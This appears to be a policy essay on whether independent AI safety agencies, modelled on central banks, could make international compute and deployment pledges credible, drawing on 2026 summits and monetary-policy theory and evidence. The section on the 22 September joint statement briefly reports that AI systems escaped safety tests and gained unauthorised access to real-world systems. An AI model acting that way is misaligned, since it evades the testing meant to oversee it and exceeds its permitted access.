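# Can independent domestic agencies make international AI safety commitments credible?

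## What countries have promised about AI, and why such promises are hard to believe

An international AI safety commitment is one government's promise to others to limit what AI its companies and agencies build or release. Most such promises concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, because of worries that criminals could use them in attacks or that people could lose control of them. These promises are hard to believe because governments know that other governments change their minds. One possible remedy comes from monetary policy. Many countries have given control of interest rates to a central bank that elected politicians cannot easily direct, partly so that people will believe the promise of stable prices. An AI safety agency with similar protection might likewise help foreign governments believe promises about AI. Whether it could depends first on what governments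 have promised and why others doubt those promises.

### Limits on computing power and limits on release

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in the specialised chips that perform them. In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit a body of data. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so a limit on compute is a rough limit on capability.

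A compute pledge is a promise to cap, license or report the computing power used for AI. For example, a country might promise that no developer on its territory will use more than 10²⁷ operations in any one training run. An inspector could translate this cap into a number of chips and a running time. A good AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a hundred thousand of them perform about 10²⁰ a second and would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the cap. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they have been running can therefore calculate the most operations a run on them could have used.

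A deployment pledge is a promise not to release or use a model until it has met agreed safety conditions. Such a pledge might read (this example is also invented), "No developer will release a new frontier model, or use it internally, until a laboratory that both governments accept has tested it and found that it cannot break into a protected computer network unaided." Covering internal use matters because a model that only its maker's staff use is about as well hidden as a training run, whereas any foreign embassy can observe a public release by buying a subscription.

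### Why a rival doubts the promise

A government has grounds to doubt such a pledge, even if it thinks the promiser sincere, when the promiser will later have a reason to break it. This is called a commitment problem. If one country caps its AI training runs and its rival quietly does not, the rival gets the stronger models and any commercial and military edge they bring. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but both prize AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins." Around the time of his meeting with Xi Jinping that month, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails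 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Company heads face the same pressure, but some have shown restraint without any assurance from the rival. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work, writing that no competitive pressure on Americans should justify recklessness. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security, and a later government would use the same argument to lift a cap.

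Being able to train AI in secret adds to the temptation to break a promise. A company can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre, and a defence ministry that does so has strong reasons to hide it. The remedy is verification, in which another country, or someone acting on its behalf, checks that a government is keeping its promise.

A toy calculation illustrates how much verification matters. Suppose that each year a country gains 3 if both sides keep a limit, 1 if neither does, 4 if it breaks the limit alone and 0 if it keeps the limit alone. In any single year, a country gains more by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Fear of losing later gains can still hold both countries to the limit, because a rival that discovers a breach will abandon the limit for good. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's gains relative to this year's,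 and p the chance each year that the rival discovers a breach. Keeping the limit is better only if d is at least 1/(1 + 2p). If every breach is discovered, d must be at least a third. If the rival has a one in ten chance of discovering a breach each year, d must be at least 83 percent. If the gain from breaking the limit alone is 10 instead of 4, as someone who believed Trump's remark would assume, d must be at least 78 percent even when discovery is certain, and 97 percent when the chance is one in ten.

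The calculation assumes that the same government stays in office with the same view of what it stands to gain, but a successor may judge its interests differently. In November 2023, at the first global AI Safety Summit, the British government announced that leading AI nations and companies had agreed on a plan for testing frontier models before and after deployment. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, now carries a notice that it dates from the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government. The testing body that Rishi Sunak's ministers set up still exists after his government left office, but nobody abroad could have counted on that in 2023.

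### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at the main AI developers and ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI before 2027, as MLex reported in *Global 'red lines' on AI essential* (2025). What governments produced in the autumn of 2026 falls well short of that. Some of it is useful, but none of it sets an enforceable limit on compute or deployment.

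The United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence"). Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

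The incident channel between the US and China has little content so far. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government can hardly break a reporting duty that nobody has defined. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

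In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides would share methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could one day support a deployment pledge, since the two governments would first need a test they both trust. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and neither government has promised the other to hold back a model that fails testing.

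Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His wording, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope unclear. He referred once to "any military decisions" and once to no "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It also partly repeats an agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans and not AI should control nuclear arms, as the UN agency ITU recorded in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Biden left office two months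 later.

The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit the size of training runs or the release of models. The firm limit on compute in that week's news came from the US Commerce Department, which further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Export controls like this do not require trust, which may be why existing compute limits take this form.

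On 22 September, leaders and ministers of a larger group of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for more in a joint statement on frontier AI. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they want mandatory testing before a model's launch, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. A law requiring the tests would come close to a deployment pledge, and the new body would be a start on verification. For now, the statement only lists what companies and governments should do. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore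 signed it. The United States and China, whose developers matter most, did not, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated the same day, lists six governments and ten companies and notes that the list remains open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

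The strongest words in the Paris Call commit the signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each national authority decides what its standards require, so a country with weak standards can comply strictly while doing little. Developers promise to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, during training and internal use as well as after release. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text contains no figure for compute, no condition that would block a release, and no deadline or penalty. It mentions verification once, in a list of urgent priorities near the beginning, and the Canadian copy omits it from that list.

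CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared risk limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union had already committed to developing shared risk thresholds for frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

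### Complying now and complying next year

Suppose that a government did sign a real cap. A foreign government would want to know whether it is complying now and whether it will still comply next year. Inspectors with enough access can answer the first question, at least in part, because it concerns facts that already exist, such as the chips in buildings, the models in use, and the test results on file. The answer to the second depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

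Even perfect inspection leaves open whether a country will keep its promise in the future. If one country's inspectors confirm that the other has kept every training run below 10²⁷ operations, they have learned very little about whether the next president will lift the cap, or whether the current one will after a scare about a competitor. The inspecting country still has to decide whether to hold back its own developers, and if it does so for a year and the other side then drops the limit, it cannot get that year back. Better verification makes future compliance a little more likely, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating, but it does not stop a government from openly withdrawing from the commitment.

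The case for an independent domestic agency rests mainly on the second question. If the law gives the power to license training runs to officials whom a president cannot dismiss for refusing a license, then the people with the most to gain from breaking the promise will not make next year's decision. Economists and political scientists call this delegation, and they have a theory of why it can make a promise believable. The agency's reports might also help with the first question, but a government that distrusts its rival will probably distrust the rival's agency and want to check for itself.

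The signers of the Paris Call have already left both the standards and the oversight to national authorities, but they did not say how independent those authorities should be of the ministers above them.

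## How handing a decision to an independent body can make a promise believable

Economists explained in the 1970s and 1980s why delegation might make a promise believable. Most of them were thinking about inflation, but the reasoning applies to any promise that a government will later want to break. Other economists have since argued that delegation achieves much less than it seems to.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

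Rivalry between countries worsens the commitment problem, but the problem can arise without it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) considers a government that wants only what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do. Even this government will announce policies that it later has good reason not to carry out.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once houses stand there, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. A government has good reason to promise inventors a monopoly before an invention exists, but once it exists, everyone else would be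 better off if they could copy it freely.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is best to announce today but no longer best to carry out once others have relied on it. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott their Nobel Prize (2004) treated this problem as the key insight of their 1977 paper. In their account, it can arise even when politicians are far-sighted and well-meaning. Once people have built houses on a flood plain, building levees is the right decision, but people built there because they expected the levees. Nothing makes next year's government take account of how its choices shape what people believe this year.

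As a remedy, they proposed rules that are hard to change and simple enough that everyone would notice a deviation. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and tax rules that take effect only after a two-year delay.

### How the temptation produces inflation and no gain

Barro and Gordon (1983) developed the inflation case into a model in which average inflation ends up too high without reducing unemployment. The version below uses squared losses, as later work on delegation did.

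Let π be this year's inflation in percent, and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed this year's wages. Let y be output and ȳ normal output, which is what the economy produces when inflation surprises nobody. Then

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

where a is the percentage by which output rises for each point of unexpected inflation. Output rises because employers have already agreed wages, so higher prices make it profitable to hire. The government dislikes inflation and would like output to be k percent above normal, because taxes and other distortions keep people working less than would be good for the country. It chooses π to minimise the cost

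L = ½π² + (λ/2)(y − ȳ − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

L = ½π² + (λ/2)(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

When the government makes its choice, people have already formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as a fixed number. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

π + λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0, so π = (λa²πᵉ + λak)/(1 + λa²)

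Take a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best to break it and produce 1.33 percent, which raises output by 1.33 percent. But people can do this calculation too. If they expect 1.33 percent, the government will choose 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it will choose 1.93. The chase ends only when people expect exactly what the government will then choose. Setting πᵉ = π in the formula gives

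π = λak

which is 2 percent here. Since nobody is surprised, output is at its normal level, and the country has 2 percent inflation with nothing to show for it. By the government's own measure, L is 4 if it makes a promise of zero inflation and keeps it, 2.67 if it breaks the promise after people have believed it, and 6 if nobody believes it in the first place.

A government can also gain from surprise inflation because it shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimated that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of American public debt, about $1 trillion, by about $10 billion.

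The same paper examined whether concern for reputation could make a government keep its promise. Suppose that after a broken promise, people expect the full 2 percent the next year and then trust the government again. Breaking the promise gains the government 1.33 now (4 minus 2.67) and loses it 2 next year (6 minus 4), so it keeps its promise if it values next year at two-thirds or more of this year. In Barro and Gordon's version, which has a simpler benefit term, the gain and the loss are equal, so a government that discounts the future at all can sustain only a less ambitious promise. A war or a supply shock increases the temptation to break the promise. Reputation therefore works best for a patient government in quiet times, and a government likely to lose the next election is unlikely to be patient.

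### Appointing someone who wants something else

The inflation rate λak is higher when the decision-maker cares more about output. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) therefore proposed giving the decision to someone who cares less about output than society does, often called a "conservative" central banker. In the example, an appointee with λ = 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4 percent. An appointee who is no more honest than the politicians can still make a believable promise of low inflation, because they have little to gain from breaking it.

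Elected politicians will regularly and sincerely complain that such an official keeps interest rates too high. But Rogoff argued in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper he presented in 1986, that they will reappoint the official anyway, because people expect lower inflation when they know the official will still be in charge next year.

The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. Suppose that after people have agreed wages, an oil crisis or a bad harvest cuts output by 3 percent. The more a decision-maker cares about output, the more they let inflation rise to soften the fall. Adding a shock ε to the output equation and solving as before gives an output change of ε/(1 + λa²). The table compares four decision-makers. Its last column gives the average of L when good and bad shocks of 3 percent are equally common, using society's λ of 0.5 for all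 four.

| Who decides | Inflation, normal year | Inflation, bad year | Output below normal, bad year | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7.50 |
| Conservative official (λ = 0.1) | 0.4% | 0.67% | 2.73% | 5.98 |
| Official who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 6.25 |
| Official with λ = 0.5 who pays a fine for inflation | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5.50 |

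The conservative official does better than either the elected government or an official who ignores output. Rogoff proved the general result that the best appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

The last row shows Carl Walsh's 1995 proposal, in which the government signs a contract with an official who has ordinary preferences and fines them a fixed amount for every point of inflation. A fine of λak per point cancels the constant pull towards inflation and leaves the official as free as before to respond to a shock. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a low enough inflation target has the same effect. In the example, the government would set the bank a target of minus 2 percent, and the bank, pulled upwards by 2 points, would deliver zero inflation.

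### Keeping the power to overrule, at a price

An official who holds firm in a disaster can do great harm. Rogoff gave the example of a country that needs to default on part of its debt through inflation to prepare for a war, but whose central bank refuses to help. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government appoints a conservative official and can overrule that official, but suffers a loss whenever it does. This override cost is whatever a government loses by setting aside, bypassing or abolishing the body to which it delegated, such as a humiliating vote in parliament or a run on the currency.

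Suppose the official has λ = 0.1, people expect 0.4 percent inflation, and overruling the official carries a penalty of 1.5 for the government, in the units of the table's last column. In a normal year the government would gain only 0.85 by taking over, so it leaves the official alone. After a bad shock of 3 percent, the official would prefer inflation of 0.67 percent, but the government would then gain 2.41 by taking over and would do so. The official anticipates this and lets inflation rise to about 1.05 percent, just enough that the government's gain from overruling no longer exceeds the penalty.

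British law similarly lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances." Lohmann's arrangement beats both an ordinary independent bank and Rogoff's conservative one if the government can choose the official's preferences and the override cost exactly, which no real legislature can do. But one implication holds even without that precision. The government in the example never has to overrule the official, because the official gives way first, so an outsider who sees that a government has never overruled its agency cannot tell whether the agency is strong or just gives way.

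### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Bennett McCallum, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), objected that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for breaking promises and "merely relocate it". A parliament that wants inflation can vote to dismiss the official who refuses to produce it. Walsh's contract is clearly open to this objection, because the government has to collect the fine for inflation in a year when it welcomes that inflation.

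In Econ Focus (2026), Anna Kovner of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond compares central bank independence to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The comparison slightly overstates how firmly independence binds a government, because the crew had orders to ignore Odysseus if he begged for release, whereas a legislature can vote to repeal the independence it granted.

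The usual reply is that taking the power back is slow, public and difficult. Rogoff pointed out that in the United States, a major change to the central bank's charter needs committee hearings and debate. For inflation, a delay may be enough, because surprise inflation works only until people renegotiate their wages. If wage contracts last one year and abolishing the central bank takes two, everyone will have renegotiated before politicians regain control. Publicity also helps, because people who can see the bill moving through the legislature have time to adjust.

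This reply depends on how long people are exposed after relying on a promise. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) quotes Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini as requiring only that changing the institution be very costly within the life of existing contracts. A two-year delay amply protects a worker with a one-year contract but does little for the owner of a power station that will take thirty years to pay for itself. A country that has held back its own AI developers is somewhere in between, depending on how quickly it could catch up.

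Overriding an independent body is slow only if someone wants to delay it. Rogoff considered the possibility that a central bank is a "mere veil" which the government will push aside whenever their interests truly conflict. His answer was that surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators will use every procedural right they have to stall. Political scientists make a similar point about veto players, the people or institutions that must consent to a policy change. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, cites two studies, by Peter Moser and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, which found that delegation strengthens commitment where veto players want different things. The same statute can therefore be hard to override in one country and very easy to override in another.

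Perino also tested McCallum's objection directly, in a model unrelated to monetary policy. A government promises to pay a firm if it completes a project, but once the work is done, the government would rather declare the project a failure and keep the money. It can write the promise into law at some cost, and repealing the law costs the same amount, so it will pay as long as the payment is smaller than the cost of repeal. Alternatively, it can let an official decide the payment, but undoing that arrangement costs exactly as much as repealing the law. If everyone knows in advance what the project is worth, delegation adds nothing and McCallum is right.

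The result changes if the project's value is uncertain. A government that fixes the sum by law overpays for projects that turn out badly, so it will commit only to a modest sum. An official who pays less for poor projects reduces this waste. The government then finds it worthwhile to spend more on making its promise hard to break, provided that the official responds at least somewhat to the project's value. On this reasoning, independence adds most when keeping a promise requires judgement. A promise that is just a single number, such as a cap on training runs, might work just as well in a statute.

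### How much the cost of revoking can achieve

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, took the reply to McCallum at its word and put a cost on revoking into the model. The government announces a Walsh-style fine for the central bank, and people then agree wages. Before the bank acts, the government may change the fine, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Let φ be the weight of that cost, so that φ = 0 means the government can change the fine freely. When the game is played once, inflation comes out at

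π = λak/(1 + φ(1 + λa²)²)

With the earlier numbers and φ = 1, the government announces a fine of 2.31 per point of inflation but then imposes only 1.38. Everyone expects this, and inflation is 0.62 percent, much better than 2 percent. But inflation reaches zero in the formula only if φ is infinite, meaning the government cares only about not changing its mind.

Jensen then let the game repeat, so that reputation also matters, and found that the cost of revoking makes a promise of zero inflation harder to keep. Without delegation, the government in the example keeps the promise if it values next year at least 67 percent as much as this year. With delegation and φ = 1, that threshold rises to 87 percent. The cost of revoking cuts the gain from cheating from 1.33 to 0.53, but it cuts the loss from being distrusted proportionally more, from 2 to 0.62. Because the institution keeps inflation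 fairly low even when people distrust the government, the government has less reason to protect its reputation.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that more insulation always means more credibility. But it applies mainly to governments whose reputation could have held them to a perfect promise without delegation. For a government that nobody would trust on reputation alone, the one-round result is the relevant one, and in that result delegation cuts inflation by more than two-thirds. Rival governments are probably closer to this second case.

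Much also depends on how the cost rises with the size of the change. If it grows with the square of the change, a very small change has almost no cost, so the government always breaks its promise to some degree. If the cost is instead the same for any change, the promise of zero inflation can hold completely, even in a single round. In the example, this happens when the fixed cost is above 1.33, the government's gain from abandoning the contract. Publicly dismissing the head of an agency has a roughly fixed cost. Trimming the agency's budget or leaving seats vacant is closer to the squared cost in Jensen's version, because each step is small and attracts little attention.

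In *Unelected Power* (2019), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that politicians can undermine an agency's independence without admitting it by appointing allies to lead it. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, find that giving central banks greater legal independence improved monetary discipline across 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. But they also describe a "seesaw effect", in which governments undo such reforms through their choice of governor.

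Rotondi answered Jensen by pointing out that the official has a reputation too. If the head of the central bank announces a target and people come to trust that person to meet it whatever the government does, then high but not infinite costs of revoking the delegation are enough. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, a later paper, similarly finds that with the right contracts, delegation can sustain zero inflation where governments that care little about the future could not do so alone. Rotondi's version requires people to trust the official separately from the government, which is plausible for a central banker with a long public record but harder to arrange for the first head of a new agency.

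### Regulators outside monetary policy

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this reasoning to regulation in the 1990s. An elected majority cannot bind the majority that follows it, so its long-term promises are hard to believe. Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating. A minister who delegates to save time or gain expertise wants an agent who will do what the minister would have done. But a government that delegates to make its promises believable needs someone who will not simply follow its wishes, since an agent who shares its preferences will also be tempted to break those promises. This person is more like a trustee than an employee, so the close political control that suits the first kind of delegation would defeat the purpose of the second.

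Water supply is a standard example. Before a company lays pipes, the government promises prices that will cover the cost. Afterwards the company cannot dig up the pipes and leave, and the government could win votes by forcing prices down. Companies that expect this will invest less. Many countries have therefore handed price-setting to regulators with fixed terms of office. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* finds the same problem in bank supervision and taxation.

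Regulators are harder to judge than central banks. Anyone can compare inflation with its target every month, but a regulator may have to weigh safety against price and innovation, and the public may never have agreed how. Tucker would insulate a body only if it has a goal that is widely supported and that outsiders can monitor, and he would give the decision to a committee of equals instead of one person. He argues that insulated agencies need public support to work as commitments, which monetary economists overlook when they rest their case on time inconsistency alone. Without that support, a regulator's most reliable defenders may be the firms it regulates, which raises the risk of capture, where the regulator comes to serve those firms.

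Majone argued that as countries become more interdependent, a government's policies increasingly depend on people abroad whom it cannot command, so the policies work only if those people find them credible. But he doubted that national regulators could make agreements between governments credible. Regulators use judgement, so a foreign government cannot easily tell strict enforcement from lax, and each country has a reason to go easy on its own firms. In his view, this helps to explain why the members of the European Union gave regulatory powers to the European Commission, which none of them controls, instead of relying on one another's national agencies.

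## What central bank independence has achieved, and for which audiences

Majone doubted that a foreign government could judge a regulator whose work consists mostly of judgement calls. Central banks are easier to judge because anyone can look up the inflation rate, and economists have spent more than thirty years measuring what central bank independence achieves. On the whole it has kept inflation lower, though much less reliably than the wording of central bank laws would suggest. In these studies, workers, firms and lenders had to believe the promise of low inflation. Foreign lenders are the closest of these to a government deciding whether to trust another country's AI pledge, but the two are still quite different.

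### Independence in law and in practice

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation tended to be higher and more variable. They found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so low inflation did not seem to harm the rest of the economy, whereas Rogoff's model predicts larger swings in output. Economics students still see their scatterplot of independence against average inflation from 1955 to 1988, for example in Mankiw's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

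Sixteen rich countries make a small and unusual sample. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored sixteen features of each central bank's statute from 0 to 1, such as the length of the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, who decides disputes with the government, and how much the bank may lend to the state. The median score on this index was almost the same for rich countries (0.33) and developing countries (0.34).

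In the industrial countries, higher scores for legal independence went with lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that moving from Belgium's score of 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 would lower inflation by about three percentage points a year. In the developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but how often the governor changed did. Cukierman and colleagues used this turnover as a sign of independence in practice, because if governors are replaced more often than elections are held, politicians can keep choosing people who will do as they ask.

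| Country | Legal index, 1980s | Governor changes a year, 1950–89 | Average inflation, 1980s (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | 143 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3 |

On this scale, Turkey's 41 means prices rose by about half every year, and Argentina's 143 means they more than quadrupled. Turkey's law was almost as protective as the American one. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, so the average governor lasted about a year. Across all the countries, the legal term of office explained no more than about 7 percent of the variation in how often governors left. Japan had low inflation despite a weak statute because its finance ministry, which strongly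 influenced the central bank, also disliked inflation.

Long tenure can also be a misleading sign of independence, because a government has no reason to replace a governor who never resists it. Iceland had the lowest turnover of governors in the sample and the highest inflation of any industrial country.

Among the industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the legal index. These limits matter because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. The rules on appointing and dismissing governors, on who makes policy and on the bank's goals added nothing that Cukierman and colleagues could detect, although countries tend to adopt such rules together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. More than thirty years later, in a policy brief on their study of 155 countries, Jung, Romelli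 and Farvaque also credited the limits on lending, together with clear objectives and the rules for settling conflicts with the government, but they did not list governors' tenure.

As a starting point for designing an AI agency, fixed terms and for-cause protection (a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated faults) have less support in the monetary evidence than two other measures. These are a flat statutory ban on what the government will be tempted to do, and a clear rule on who makes the final decision.

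### Whether independence is the cause

Independence and low inflation could also be correlated because high inflation damages a central bank's standing and makes its governor easier to replace. Cukierman and colleagues found evidence for effects in both directions, because governor turnover in one decade helped to predict inflation in the next, and inflation helped to predict turnover.

The economist Adam Posen suggested that central bank independence and low inflation have a common cause. Where banks and other creditors have political influence, they will push for both, and the central bank's statute may itself do little to lower inflation. Broz (2002), in *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes*, tried to account for this by controlling for the size of each country's financial sector. A larger sector went with lower inflation, but the link was not statistically significant,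 and his other results survived. Size is a crude measure of political influence, so this weakens Posen's objection but doesn't refute it. If Posen is right, an independent body still does some good, but only while it has powerful supporters.

Research on this subject also suffers from publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to appear in journals. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) combined 59 studies and found significant bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation after allowing for it. The link between governor turnover and inflation has held up less well. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), which used a very large sample of countries, found that this link often became insignificant once other influences were included, and that it was significant only when the sample included countries with very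 high inflation.

Jung and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation by studying reforms that governments made under peer pressure, after other countries in their region had reformed. The method assumes that a neighbour's reform affects a country's money supply only by encouraging that country to reform too. This is questionable because neighbours also trade with each other and suffer the same shocks. If the assumption holds, stronger legal independence reduced excess money growth (growth in the money supply beyond the growth of the economy), and the full effect took ten years. The brief reports a reduction of 21 percent for a rise of one percentage point in the index. That is implausibly large, since an ordinary reform moves the index by many points, so the figure probably describes a move from the bottom of the scale to the top.

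The ten-year delay is a problem for a new AI agency. Any credibility a central bank gains from a statute seems to come slowly, but a rival government has to decide now about next year's training runs.

Regional histories fit the general picture but are weaker evidence for it. *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness* (Gershenson, Akbal and colleagues, 2026) reports that average inflation in the Middle East, the Caucasus and Central Asia fell from about 9 percent in 1981–1999 to 5 percent in 2000–2019, while central banks there gained independence. But inflation also fell in most other regions over those years. Countries in the region that fixed their exchange rates, which leaves the central bank less discretion, also did well on inflation.

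### Who notices when a government interferes

Broz argues that statutes have failed in so many countries because outsiders cannot see what happens between a government and its central bank. A minister can threaten the governor in private and, if inflation then rises, blame an unforeseen shock. A fixed exchange rate is much easier to watch, because a government that prints too much money eventually runs out of foreign reserves and has to devalue in public. Independence therefore needs observers who are free to complain, such as opposition parties, a financial press and creditors.

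He tested this on 69 countries between 1973 and 1989, using Cukierman and colleagues' index of legal central bank independence and a measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in countries scoring above eight on the democracy measure, and the effect was modest. Political openness without legal independence did not lower inflation either. Fixed exchange rates lowered inflation in democracies and autocracies alike, and autocracies were more likely to choose them.

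In countries with few civil liberties, greater central bank independence on paper was associated with higher inflation. Broz calls this a puzzle and guesses that the governments with the least credibility go to the greatest lengths to profess their bank's independence. *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (Bodea and Hicks 2015), which covers 78 countries from 1973 to 2008, also distinguishes democracies from dictatorships, where political interference is more likely. Jung and colleagues likewise find that reform had a significant effect in democracies and none in autocracies.

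If this reasoning holds for AI, a government with closed politics would gain little credibility abroad by setting up an independent agency, and would do better to offer something foreigners can observe directly, such as the number of chips in a building. A government with open politics could gain more from an agency, although foreigners would rely on its journalists and legislators to report interference. Broz thinks domestic audiences are better than foreign ones at spotting back-channel pressure because they know the people and the local politics.

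Spotting interference is of little use if nobody can stop it. In *The limits of delegation* (2003), Keefer and Stasavage found that delegation strengthens commitment where veto players want different things. If two parties with different views must both agree to override the bank, its decision will probably suit one of them better than the likely alternative, and that party will block the override. Politicians also replaced fewer central bank governors where there were several veto players.

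Broz also tested the number of veto players. Having more of them was associated with lower inflation, but the result just missed statistical significance, while his result about open politics held. His sample was small, and countries with open politics usually also have several veto players, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. For an AI agency, Broz would ask whether a secret instruction to approve a training run would leak, and Keefer and Stasavage would ask whether anyone who wanted the limit could block its repeal. Neither condition makes up for the lack of the other, because a leak does no harm to a government that can abolish the agency openly, and a legislature cannot defend the agency against pressure it never hears about.

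### What lenders charge for a doubt

Foreign lenders have asked for independent central banks for a century. Cukierman and colleagues note that in the 1920s, countries recovering from hyperinflation often received international loans only if their central banks had the mandate and authority to keep prices and exchange rates stable. More recently, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has attached similar conditions to its loans, and Jung and colleagues report that these conditions typically raised legal independence, especially in developing countries. *International finance and central bank independence* (Bodea and Hicks, 2015) studies how independence spread from country to country and how it affected the flow and cost of capital.

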